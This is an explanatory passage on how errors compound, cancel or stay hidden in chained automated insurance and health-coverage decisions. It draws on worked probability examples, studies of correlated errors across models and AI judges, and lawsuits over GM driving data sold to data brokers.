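# How errors spread through chained automated decisions in insurance underwriting and claims

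## The chain of automated decisions from application to appeal

An insurance policy is a contract in which a company, the insurer, promises to pay for certain losses in return for a regular payment, the premium. The insurer decides whom to cover, what to charge and, when a customer reports a loss and asks for money (a claim), whether to pay. Employees used to make these decisions file by file. Software now makes or prepares many of them as chained decisions, in which each program uses the previous program's output, such as a score, as an input. Earlier steps are upstream, later ones are downstream, and a handoff is the point where one step's output passes to the next.

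In underwriting, an insurer chooses whom to cover and on what terms. Claims handling starts when the customer reports a loss and ends in a payment or a refusal. The two may happen years apart, and different departments usually run them, but both use the same customer file. The cause of an adverse decision (a denial, a higher price, a non-renewal or an early end to paid care) can therefore be many steps before the one that produced the decision letter.

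### A homeowner's path through the chain

A hypothetical homeowner, Ruth Keller, wants to insure her house. On the application she gives her address, the type of building, the year the roof was installed and any past claims, and a broker types her answers into the insurer's system. Every later step relies on that record. In the first, a program uses her name and address to order more data.

Those data come from companies that most customers have never dealt with. The US National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate their work, has drafted a questionnaire on insurers' use of AI, and twelve states joined a trial of it in 2026. The draft, printed in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), lists 24 types of data that a model might use, including aerial images, driving behavior, household composition,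 job history, social media and voice analysis. It also lists ready-made risk scores, and an insurer that buys one starts its own chain of decisions with the output of someone else's model.

The insurer's model then combines the application with the purchased data into a risk score, a number that predicts a person's or property's future losses. Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026) gives the example of a home insurer that enters home type, roof age and location and gets back the probability of a loss during the policy period. In the acceptance step, a rule or an employee uses the score to refuse the application or offer a policy, sets the price, and may add conditions such as an exclusion, a kind of damage the policy does not cover. Keller, her mortgage lender and the claims department all rely on the resulting policy, and the claims department has little reason to ask how the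 conditions were set.

Home policies commonly run for a year. At renewal, the insurer repeats much of the process, using new data where it has bought some and the old file otherwise. It then either offers a new price or declines to renew.

After a hailstorm, Keller submits a report and photographs, which claim intake turns into a claim record with a date, a cause, an estimated size and a route. Simple claims go to quick payment and the rest go to an adjuster (an employee who assesses losses). Two checks rely on that record. Fraud screening compares the claim with patterns from past cases and may flag it for investigators. Coverage screening compares the cause and date of the damage with the terms of the policy. The adjuster, or a program in simple cases, uses both results to pay or deny the claim. The outcome also enters Keller's claims history, which her insurer will consult at the next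 renewal and other insurers can buy, so it becomes an input to later chains of decisions.

If the insurer denies the claim, the policyholder can appeal by submitting her objections and any new evidence. Someone then reviews the claim again, often using the same file. After that, she can complain to the state regulator or sue.

Suppose Keller replaced her roof in 2018, but the broker typed 2008. When she applies in 2025, the insurer's system calculates that the roof is seventeen years old. The insurer doesn't cover hail damage to roofs older than fifteen years, so the system adds a hail exclusion and issues the policy. The next spring, hail breaks the shingles. Coverage screening finds the exclusion, and the insurer denies the claim. Every program worked as designed, but with the wrong year. Keller's photographs show a roof much newer than the one on file, so a fraud model that checks for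 mismatches could even treat the evidence of the mistake as a sign of dishonesty. The denial letter cites the hail exclusion but not the year 2008, so her appeal will probably address the hail damage rather than the wrong date.

### Health insurance and Medicare Advantage

In US health insurance, the first half of the chain is shorter because federal law has barred insurers since 2014 from rejecting applicants for comprehensive individual coverage, or charging them more, based on their health. The consequential decisions come later, many of them before there is a bill to pay.

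*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, sorts these decisions by when the insurer makes them. In prior authorization, the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. In concurrent review, it decides during treatment, for instance whether to pay for another week in a nursing facility. Retrospective review comes after treatment. People in the field often use the term "utilization review" for decisions about whether the patient medically needs the service. In each case, the insurer receives a doctor's request or bill, with diagnosis codes and medical records, and approves or denies it. The hospital relies on prior authorization to schedule an operation, and the claims system may later check for that approval before paying. A denial at prior authorization can end the chain, because many patients will not go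 ahead with care they would have to pay for themselves.

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers run that coverage and the government pays them for each member. According to KFF, federal rules from 2023 forbid these insurers from using algorithms that ignore a patient's individual circumstances when deciding whether care is medically necessary, and require a health professional to review any denial based on medical necessity.

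Appeals are also more formal than in home insurance. A patient first files an internal appeal asking the insurer to reconsider. People with private coverage can then take certain disputes to external review, where an independent organization decides.

Part of the chain now lies outside the insurer. KFF describes clinics where generative AI writes the summary of a visit, which then goes automatically into the patient's electronic record and on to other systems. An error in that summary enters the chain before the insurer does anything. KFF also warns that, at the insurer, incorrect or missing input can lead to wrong decisions even when AI handles only administrative tasks.

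Customers have limited ways to catch bad inputs at the source. In the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, published in 2025, 30 of 84 insurers said they tell consumers what data they collect, and how they use it, beyond the data covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports. Only 24 of the 84 had a process for applicants to contest an adverse underwriting decision, though some of the other 60 may make few such decisions.

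### Rules, models and agents

"Automated" covers three kinds of system, and they go wrong in different ways.

The oldest kind of automated decision is the fixed rule, such as one that excludes hail damage if the roof is older than fifteen years. A person wrote the rule, the same input always gives the same output, and anyone who has the rule and the input can work out why a case ended as it did. An absurd input goes through unless somebody wrote another rule to catch it. Health insurers have long used decision trees of this sort to approve treatment.

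An insurer fits a statistical model to thousands of past policies or claims, using a procedure that finds the weights that best connect features such as roof age or diagnosis with the result. The simplest widely used model is the generalized linear model, which adds or multiplies the effects of separate features. Machine-learning models find more complex patterns but are harder to explain. Both kinds produce estimates, which may be accurate on average across ten thousand homes and badly wrong for one of them. Any gaps or bias in the old records will carry over into the new scores.

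The third kind is the language-model agent. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and an agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out several steps of a task with little supervision between them. NAIC's draft defines agentic AI as systems that pursue objectives "across multiple steps without requiring human input at each stage". A rule or a statistical model normally handles one step in the chain, and engineers decide in advance where its output goes. An agent might read the claim, look up the policy, request a document, choose what to do next and issue the payment, making several of the handoffs itself. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC working group in August 2026 that one error by such a system can trigger others and spread through a workflow before a person can step in.

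A single chain can combine different kinds of system. For example, a model produces a fraud score, a fixed rule sends everything above a cutoff to investigators, and a language model drafts the letter to the customer. The documented cases involve all three kinds. Plaintiffs describe Cigna's claim screening as close to a fixed rule, nH Predict is a statistical forecast, and the evidence on agents comes mostly from experiments.

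That last imbalance reflects how new AI agents are to insurance. Imsirovic said that agentic AI in insurance was still mostly in early pilots, and that the deployments he saw were largely in lower-stakes roles such as answering common questions. But in *Insurance AI's Next Test* (Blosfield, 2026), the head of ACORD, which sets data standards for insurers, says companies are beginning to look toward agentic AI as their next phase. Hemenway (2026) reported in November, in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*, that Allstate, one of the largest US home and auto insurers, plans to offer customers such an assistant.

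### How many insurers use AI, and where

The most recent official figures by step come from NAIC's health survey, which sixteen states sent out in October 2024 with responses due by January 2025. Of the 93 insurers that responded, 78 (84%) were using AI. The survey counted generalized linear models as AI but excluded scorecards that map a customer's characteristics to a decision by fixed rule, so an insurer could deny claims by fixed rule and truthfully answer that it used no AI.

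| Area of work | AI in production | Planned | No use and no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 42 | 18 | 33 |
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 | 18 | 33 |
| Claims adjudication (deciding what to pay) | 31 | 19 | 43 |
| Product pricing and plan design | 22 | 37 | 34 |
| Prior authorization | 18 | 44 | 31 |

Each row adds up to the 93 insurers. Higher percentages also circulate. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo to NAIC from Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, puts claims adjudication at 62% "in production", but that figure matches 31 of the 50 insurers that had or planned AI there. Those 31 are a third of all respondents. The pricing row also needs careful reading because, according to the same memo, no insurer had put AI into production to calculate rates.

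Prior authorization had the fewest insurers with systems in production and the most with plans for them. Sixteen insurers expected to start within a year, so if they kept to schedule, 34 would have had systems in production by early 2026.

Many more insurers are using or considering AI to approve requests than to deny them. Among the 76 insurers that sell individual coverage, NAIC found 52 using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 29 of them had it in production. Only nine were using, planning or exploring it for denial, and four had it in production. One insurer described a model meant to approve requests or send them to a person for ordinary review, but never to deny them. Such a model still determines which requests the person sees.

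The NAIC also asked how much of the work ran without people. It used three categories: automation, in which no person intervenes; augmentation, in which the model suggests an answer to a person who decides; and support, in which the model supplies information without suggesting an answer. Excluding generalized linear models, 54 of 84 insurers put the automated share of their algorithms at zero, and another 21 put it at 5%. These figures are self-reported, and they reveal little about how one program's output affects later decisions. A program that pulls the wrong diagnosis out of a medical record counts only as support, yet the nurse or doctor who decides the case may rely on it completely. Imsirovic's account of current practice suggests that this arrangement is common, since insurers mostly use AI in underwriting to turn unstructured documents into structured data, and in claims to write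 summaries for adjusters.

For other kinds of insurance the official numbers are older. Humphreys puts the share of insurers that use AI, plan to use it or are exploring it at 92% for health, 88% for auto, 70% for home and 58% for life. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the auto and home surveys excluded generalized linear models, which the health and life surveys included. *Life Insurance AI/ML Survey Results* (Gaffney, 2023) dates the auto report to December 2022, the home report to August 2023 and the life report to December 2023. Humphreys acknowledged in InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* that the time between surveys skews the comparison.

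Hilton (2023), in *NAIC*, reported that 54% of 194 home insurers were using, planning to use or exploring AI for claims, 47% for underwriting, 42% for fraud detection and 35% for setting rates. Claims also led among auto insurers, ahead of marketing and fraud detection, and only a minority of companies had AI in underwriting or rating (Hilton, 2023, in *NAIC survey*).

Private research suggests that use has since spread. Recamara (2026), in *AI now mainstream at North American insurers*, reported that the rating agency Moody's found two-thirds of the region's insurers and brokers had AI in production across core operations. A separate official count of newer systems may follow. At its fall 2026 meeting, NAIC planned to adopt a questionnaire on which insurers would report, for each area of work, how many generative or agentic models they run that directly affect consumers.

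## How errors multiply, cancel or stay hidden

The effect of a mistake like Ruth Keller's wrong roof year depends on how later steps use it. In some chains, a decision is right only if every step is right. In others, any one of several programs can stop a claim. In a third kind, a second program has to confirm what the first one found. The same error rate at each step leads to very different results in these three arrangements.

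### Steps that must all be right

Suppose a claim passes through five steps, each right in 95% of cases, and the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so more than a fifth of claims contain at least one mistake. In general, n independent steps that are each right with probability p are all right with probability pⁿ.

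*GraphFlow* (2026), a paper on software for automated workflows, applies this formula to a measured rate. In a pilot, 97.08% of attempts to create an order in an electronic health record succeeded. At that rate, five independent steps of the same kind would all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten about 74%. By the same formula, if an insurer replaces one program that is right in 90% of cases with a chain of five, each new step must be right in 97.9% of cases for the chain to match the original program's accuracy.

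Real steps are seldom independent. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks at each handoff between language-model agents, calls the formula "useful only as intuition" because later agents build on what earlier ones passed along. Dependence can also reduce the number of flawed claims. If the five steps tend to fail on the same difficult files, the mistakes are concentrated in fewer claims, and the share with no mistake can be as high as 95%. If they never fail on the same file, that share falls to 75%. Assuming independence therefore gives close to the highest possible number of flawed claims, but it doesn't show how serious the flaws are. In one of *Maat*'s examples, a wrong insurance amount leads to a payout that violates the contract despite coming with a formal explanation.

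Format checks rarely catch such errors. The year 2008 on Keller's application has four digits and falls in a plausible range, so it would pass any test for a valid date.

### Mistakes that disappear, for a while

A wrong input does not always produce a wrong decision. Suppose the broker had typed 2014 instead of 2018. In 2025 the insurer's system would have calculated that the roof was eleven years old, under the fifteen-year limit, and Keller would have received the same hail coverage as with the right date. But the mistake would still be in her file. At the 2030 renewal the system would calculate the roof's age as sixteen instead of twelve and apply the hail exclusion, five years after the typing error.

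Most errors change a price only a little, but they can compound because many pricing models multiply the effects of separate features. If five of those effects are each 10% too high, the price comes out 61% too high. If three are 10% too high and two are 10% too low, the errors mostly cancel, and the price is only 8% too high. Errors cancel only if they point in different directions, and a single faulty data source may push many of them the same way. Cancellation also hides errors from an auditor who looks only at the final price.

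No general theory predicts whether errors in a chain of agents will multiply, cancel or stay hidden. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the conditions under which such chains amplify or dampen errors as an open question, and the experiments so far measure particular set-ups.

### When any flag is enough

Insurers often run several screens on a claim, such as checks for fraud, coverage and duplicate bills, and a flag from any one of them can delay or stop payment. The important errors here are false positives, which are valid claims or sound applicants that a step wrongly flags for an adverse decision. If five independent screens each wrongly flag 5% of valid claims, 22.6% of valid claims get at least one flag. With ten screens, the figure is 40.1%. For n independent screens that each have a false positive rate of f, the share is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If each screen is evaluated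 separately, every evaluation can correctly show that 95% of valid claims pass, but none will show the combined rate.

Overlap between the screens' errors helps in this arrangement. If all five screens wrongly flagged the same claims, only 5% of valid claims would be affected, compared with 25% if no two screens wrongly flagged the same claim.

Medicine has better data than insurance on how repeated errors combine, because doctors often repeat a test and later learn who was ill. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses results from a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. Among 1,299 people without cancer, the first test gave 129 false positives. The second added 48 people, for a total of 177, or 13.6%. Independent tests with the first test's error rate would have wrongly flagged 18.9% at least once. The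 actual total was lower because the two tests' false positives overlapped.

### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

Even an accurate fraud screen can be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. That 1% is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the feature the screen looks for. If the screen catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the valid claims, it flags 90 of the 100 frauds and 495 of the 9,900 valid claims. Only 15.4% of those 585 flagged claims are fraudulent.

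This last figure is the screen's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct. If b is the base rate, s the share of frauds that the screen catches and f its false positive rate, then:

positive predictive value = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

With a base rate of 10%, the same screen would have a positive predictive value of 66.7%. An insurer that tests its fraud screen on files in which fraud is unusually common will therefore greatly overestimate the share of flagged claims that will be fraudulent in ordinary use.

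Suppose a second screen with the same rates checks the 585 flagged claims, and the insurer acts only if both screens flag a claim. If the second screen is independent of the first, it confirms 81 of the 90 frauds but only about 25 of the 495 valid claims. The positive predictive value rises to 76.6%, but the insurer now misses 19 of the 100 frauds instead of 10. In general, n independent screens that must all agree catch a fraction sⁿ of the frauds and wrongly flag a fraction fⁿ of the valid claims.

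The results also depend on how the insurer combines the screens. If it acted when either screen flagged a claim, it would catch 99 frauds but also flag about 965 valid claims, and the positive predictive value would fall to 9.3%.

A second screen that copies the first flags the same 585 claims, of which 15.4% are still fraudulent. The only change is that each file now contains two warnings.

### Correlated errors

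Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between full independence and copying. Their errors are correlated, meaning that the two steps tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so the second seldom catches the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. Applied to two screens with false positive rates f₁ and f₂, it is:

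share of valid claims that both flag = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

The first part is the overlap expected from independent screens. The second part is the extra overlap from correlation, where ρ (rho) is 0 for independent errors and 1 for two screens with identical errors. The same accuracy figures can be consistent with a wide range of overlap. Two screens with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong in 0.5% of cases if they are independent, and in as many as 5% if every mistake of the better one is also a mistake of the other.

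Applying the formula to the two fraud screens, with the same correlation for frauds and for valid claims, gives these results for 10,000 claims:

| Correlation (ρ) | Frauds that both screens flag | Valid claims that both screens flag | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 25 | 76.6% |
| 0.25 | 83 | 142 | 36.9% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 260 | 24.8% |
| 1 | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |

A correlation of only 0.25 removes almost two-thirds of the improvement. False positives are rare, so even a modest tendency for the two screens to make them on the same claims multiplies the number that remain after both screens.

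Measured correlations are often at least that high. In the stool-test data, the second test was positive for 8.5% of people without cancer, so if the errors were independent, about 11 of the 129 people with a false positive on the first test would have had another on the second. Fanshawe and colleagues' figures show that 63 did, and that the correlation was 0.48. Something other than cancer, such as harmless bleeding, probably set off the test both times in many of these patients. Similarly, two fraud screens can both flag an honest insurance claim because it is unusual.

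Language models share errors too. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether simple statements were true and found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors. Up to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different developers' families helped little, and each model's error rate mattered more than its family. For one method of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity, such pairing lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

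Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

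effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The panel's nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was barely more accurate than its best member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation, 0.206, among ten AI judges, but a unanimous verdict still provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

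Many of the models in these tests are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that more accurate pairs agreed more often on the same wrong answer, even after allowing for developer and size. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

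Kim and colleagues also simulated what this does to people who apply to several companies. In the simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. With random rankings, 0.3% of applicants got no interviews. When each employer ranked résumés with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. An insurance applicant refused by one company can try another, but this protects them less if the two insurers buy the same risk score or use models that make similar errors.

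Errors in a chain can also be correlated because two steps read the same record. Two coverage programs from rival companies, with no code in common, would both calculate that Keller's roof was seventeen years old. Testing each program on correct files would not reveal the correlation, because it comes from the input.

Human reviewers can also repeat earlier errors. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that when AI assembles and summarizes the evidence, a medical reviewer may start with a preconceived idea of the right answer. If the summary omits a failed earlier treatment, a doctor who reads only the summary will miss it too, which makes the review more like the copied screen than the independent one.

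### What gets lost at a handoff

A decision can be wrong even when no step makes a mistake, because a step passed on its best guess without the uncertainty. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, illustrate this with a hypothetical patient who comes to an emergency department with chest discomfort. An AI tool estimates the probability of each of five possible causes, and a second table gives the risk that a patient with each condition will die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days. The last column below shows the product of the two.

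| Possible cause | Probability | 30-day risk with this cause | Contribution to the patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroesophageal disease (such as acid reflux) | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (reduced blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery) | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |

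The contributions add up to 5.57%. The doctor asks the insurer to approve a scan that could rule out the serious causes. In this example, the insurer covers the scan if the patient's risk is at least 2%, so it approves the request when it has all five probabilities.

But a prior-authorization request normally includes a diagnosis code. If the code is for the most likely diagnosis, gastroesophageal disease, the insurer's rule looks up a risk of 0.1% and denies the scan. The AI tool correctly identified the most likely cause, but the error came from treating a patient who probably had a harmless condition as if they certainly had it.

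Sending part of the list can be just as bad. Suppose the request includes only the two harmless causes, which have a combined probability of 70%, and the insurer's system rescales them to total 100%. The calculated risk is again 0.1%. If the request included only the three serious causes, the same rescaling would give about 18%, so the decision would depend on which codes were sent. Humpherys and Jones suggest reporting the total probability of the causes left off the list. If the insurer knows that unlisted causes account for 30% and carry risks of 10% to 50%, it can calculate that the patient's total risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%, and approve the scan without the full list.

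A rule can also produce a bad decision even when the information is complete. If the insurer approves scans only when a serious cause is more likely than not, this patient would be denied one, because the three serious causes have a combined probability of 30%. But a test may be worth doing at a probability far below 50% when the condition kills or causes cardiac arrest in half the people who have it.

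Humpherys and Jones prove that passing on only the most likely label leads to the same decision as passing on the full list if the label's risk is far enough from the insurer's threshold. The distance must be greater than the total probability of the other causes multiplied by the largest difference between their risks and the label's. Here the label's risk is 1.9 percentage points below the threshold and the product is about 24 points, so the proof doesn't guarantee the same decision. With these risks, the condition would be met only if the probability of gastroesophageal disease were above roughly 96%.

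The full calculation needs accurate probabilities, and it assumes that everyone with a given diagnosis faces the risk in the table. That assumption may be badly wrong for a frail patient, and the authors acknowledge that the full calculation can then do worse than a well-chosen label. Still, an insurer that receives only a code cannot tell an almost certain diagnosis from a guess.

The same loss occurs whenever a cutoff turns a score into a flag. If an insurer sends every claim with a fraud score above 0.70 to its investigators, a claim at 0.71 and a claim at 0.99 arrive with the same flag. Unless the insurer also sends the scores, the investigators cannot tell which claim barely passed the cutoff.

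### When old decisions become new inputs

The calculations so far follow a claim through the chain once, but an error can come back long after the claim has closed.

Errors can spread through a customer's claims history. Connecticut Insurance Department's *Get a C.L.U.E. to your claims history* describes a database that holds seven years of auto and home claims. Insurers report every claim they pay, formally deny or open a file for, and consult the database when they underwrite a policy. The department's *What is C.L.U.E.?* confirms that reporting a denied claim is legal under current law, as long as the customer made a claim and did not just ask about coverage.

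Keller's denied hail claim could therefore affect her applications to other insurers for seven years. She can ask LexisNexis, the data company that handles corrections, to look into an entry. But LexisNexis checks the entry with the insurer that reported it, and that insurer's file still lists her roof as dating from 2008. The insurer would correctly confirm that it denied the claim.

Errors can also spread through training data. Mello and colleagues warn that an AI tool trained on an insurer's past decisions may treat old denials as proof that the care was inappropriate. In their example, a tool predicts whether an appeal will succeed. If the insurer has usually rejected appeals of a certain kind, the tool will predict that the next one will fail, which gives the insurer a reason to keep denying such requests. Testing the tool against past decisions would show high accuracy, because the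 old mistakes would count as correct answers.

Better records would solve only part of this problem, since a refusal often prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. An insurer that turns down a homeowner never sees what claims she would have made. If a patient goes without an operation after a denial, nobody can observe how it would have turned out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Appeals reveal some mistakes, but patients contest only a small and unrepresentative share of denials, so overturn rates do not show how often denials are wrong.

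*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites evidence from lending that testing a credit model on approved applicants gives systematically wrong estimates of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove with a small example that retraining can make matters worse. In lending terms, every applicant would repay, but the lender's model approves only one type, which makes up 10% of applicants. The lender sees them all repay and retrains the model on their data. The new model puts the greatest possible weight on the trait that separates the approved 10% from everyone else, whereas a model trained on data from all applicants would put no weight on it. Further retraining cannot fix the error, because every new batch of data comes from the same 10%.

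Fraud detection has the reverse problem, since insurers learn the truth mainly about the claims they suspect. *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020) examined a couple of million claims at one company. Each year, fewer than 1% went through a formal fraud investigation, and fewer than half of those turned out to be fraudulent. The company had no firm answer for the claims it didn't investigate. Such a company does not know its base rate of fraud, which the fraud calculation above assumed.

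*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that always investigates the claim with the highest fraud score and updates its model with the result. Each simulated claim has two characteristics, which raise the chance of fraud by the same amount. The insurer ends up investigating only claims in which both characteristics are at their maximum. These claims reveal the combined effect of the two characteristics but not how much each one contributes. After 1,000 investigations, the model's estimates have settled on wrong values.

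As a remedy, Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims for investigation partly at random. Claims with high scores are still more likely to be investigated, but those with low scores have some chance too. This strategy found the right values in the simulation, though they have not proved that it always will. The drawback for customers is that some people with unremarkable claims would be investigated mainly so that the insurer can improve its model.

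### When a chain is safer than a single step

Extra steps can make decisions safer only if they add information or catch mistakes. A program might catch the wrong year, 2008, in Keller's application by looking up the building permit for her new roof, which comes from a different source, but not by rereading the application. This check would be most useful before the policy takes effect, when correcting the year also corrects the later decisions that depend on it.

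A check must also do more good than harm. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, states the condition for a step that is right with probability p. Let c be the share of errors that the check catches and r the share of those that it repairs. Let f be the share of correct results that it wrongly flags, and b the share of those that its attempted repair spoils. The check helps only if:

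(1 − p)cr > pfb

The left side is the share of all cases that the check repairs, and the right side is the share it damages. The paper tests a business-analysis agent made by the author's own company, Leni, in which a small separate model checks spreadsheet work. The check caught about 20% of errors and repaired about 75% of those, with no observed damage to correct work. Adding such a check to each of the five 95% steps would raise the chance that all five are right from 77.4% to 80.5%. But if the check also flagged 10% of correct results and spoiled a fifth of those, the chance would fall to 72.8%.

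Dastidar also found signs that the checker should be separate from whatever it checks. The small model rescued 6 of 400 spreadsheet tasks, while the large model that had produced the spreadsheets rescued 2 when it checked its own work. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they fit the evidence on correlated errors.

The spread of errors also depends on the order of the steps and what each step has the power to decide. A confirming step reviews only the cases that the previous step sends it. In the fraud example, the 10 frauds that the first screen misses never reach the second, so improving the second screen would not catch them. Similarly, when a program approves requests and refers difficult ones to a doctor, the doctor can correct a wrong referral but not a wrong approval. Because the program cannot deny care by itself, this design is fairly safe for the patient as long as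 the doctor does not treat the referral as a reason to deny.

Whether a confirming step is worthwhile depends on how the insurer weighs missed frauds against wrongly flagged customers. In the fraud example, adding an independent second screen lets 9 more frauds through and spares about 470 honest customers an adverse decision. With a correlation of 0.25 between the screens, it lets about 7 more frauds through and spares about 350 honest customers, but most of the claims that both screens flag are valid.

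## Driving scores and roof scores bought from data companies

Insurers buy many of the scores they use. A driving score or a roof score arrives as a finished number, which one company has calculated from data that another may have collected. Two groups of lawsuits over driving data have put much of this work on the public record. No court has decided whether the plaintiffs' account is true. The rulings so far concern motions to dismiss, which judges decide by assuming that the allegations are correct.

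### From a GM car to an insurance quote

*In re Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection* (2026), a 202-page ruling issued on April 22 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, contains the fullest account of the first chain. Drivers sued General Motors (GM), its subsidiary OnStar and two data companies, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions. They say GM sold their telematics, the driving data that a car or phone collects and sends to a company.

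According to the plaintiffs, the chain starts with more than 200 sensors in the car. Small onboard computers process the readings and pass them to a unit that sends them to GM over the cellular network, some in real time and some after each trip. GM has built the equipment for OnStar, its emergency and navigation service, into all its cars since the 2015 models. In 2016 it added Smart Driver, a program that gave drivers feedback on their driving. Smart Driver logged late-night trips, unfastened seatbelts, speeds above 80 miles per hour, and every time the driver braked or accelerated hard.

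GM then sold the data to Verisk and LexisNexis, along with names, home addresses and vehicle identification numbers, so the buyers could connect a trip with a person. LexisNexis bought data from 2017 to 2019 in one purchase and received regular deliveries until 2024. Each data company calculated a score for each driver and charged insurers for access to its database. When someone asked for a quote, an insurer could look up the score and use it to set a price. The plaintiffs say that by 2022 LexisNexis had contracts with insurers that held 42% of the US car insurance market, including five of the ten largest.

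LexisNexis rewarded volume by guaranteeing GM a minimum annual payment if GM supplied data from a certain percentage of the vehicles it sold that year. Smalley (2026), in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*, reports that state attorneys general allege dealers had a similar incentive, because their employees received bonuses for enrolling customers in Smart Driver and GM ranked dealerships by enrollment. The states say GM sold data from nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*.

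California's investigators found that GM had sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to the same two companies. The California Attorney General's *Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that those drivers did not pay higher premiums as a result, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. The law applied at the last step in the chain, after the data had been sold. The Attorney General says that drivers in other states did pay more because of the sales.

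### What the drivers say was wrong

The most common complaint in the GM case is that the reports left out the circumstances. Braking hard to avoid a child is recorded as the same hard-braking event as braking hard because of following too closely. The plaintiffs say that GM's cars also have cameras and sensors for road conditions and collisions. However, the insurer's report mainly shows event counts, trip times and mileage. Information is lost in the same way when a diagnosis code replaces a list of possible causes, except that here the missing information may have existed inside the car.

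The plaintiffs also object to how the data companies classify driving. A report can count driving over 80 miles per hour as high-speed driving even where the speed limit allows it, and the companies differ in what they classify as bad driving. The same trip could therefore produce a good record at one company and a poor one at another, even if both measured it accurately.

A more serious problem is that a report can attribute one person's driving to another. Twenty-eight of the named plaintiffs say their reports included trips by other people who had permission to drive their cars. LexisNexis and Verisk answer that insurers assess risk by the vehicle, so it does not matter who was driving. That is reasonable as long as the record stays with the vehicle. Suppose Ruth Keller's nephew borrows her car every weekend and brakes hard. An insurer pricing that car has good reason to count his driving.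 But if he moves away, or if she sells the car and insures another, a report under her name will still contain his braking. The Georgia court similarly said that the reports named individuals and that the information would follow them when their households or cars changed.

Fewer plaintiffs, nine by the court's list, identified plain factual mistakes. Five of them dispute the driving data itself, such as trip times or the number of hard-braking events. The data for one of the five showed many trips of about a mile or less, lasting under five minutes, with several hard-braking and acceleration events. The other four found wrong addresses, a wrong date of birth, a lien that did not exist, or names and a Social Security number belonging to somebody else. The data companies stress that 42 of the 47 plaintiffs point to no specific error in their driving data, which is consistent with the court's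 list.

These numbers cannot give an error rate, because people who join a lawsuit are not a random sample of drivers. Most people also have no independent log of their driving, so they could not tell whether a report of eleven hard-braking events should show seven. But some LexisNexis reports allegedly showed a negative number of events, which a simple format check would have rejected.

The evidence that the reports raised premiums is mostly their timing. One plaintiff, Chad Weaver, says that the insurer USAA obtained his LexisNexis report on about December 7, 2023, and told him the same month that insuring his Corvette would cost about $50 more per month. He had had no accidents, claims or speeding tickets that could explain the increase. The data companies reply that premiums also depend on age, driving experience, other household members and nationwide trends. The US consumer price index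 for car insurance rose by about 20% during 2023. Isolating the score's effect would require running USAA's pricing formula with and without it. The plaintiffs may be able to request the information needed for that comparison now that the case is going ahead.

### Passengers recorded as drivers

The second chain begins with a phone. In *In re Allstate and Arity consumer privacy litigation*, 39 people who had bought car insurance are suing Allstate and Arity, a technology company in the same group. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled on their complaint on March 3, 2026.

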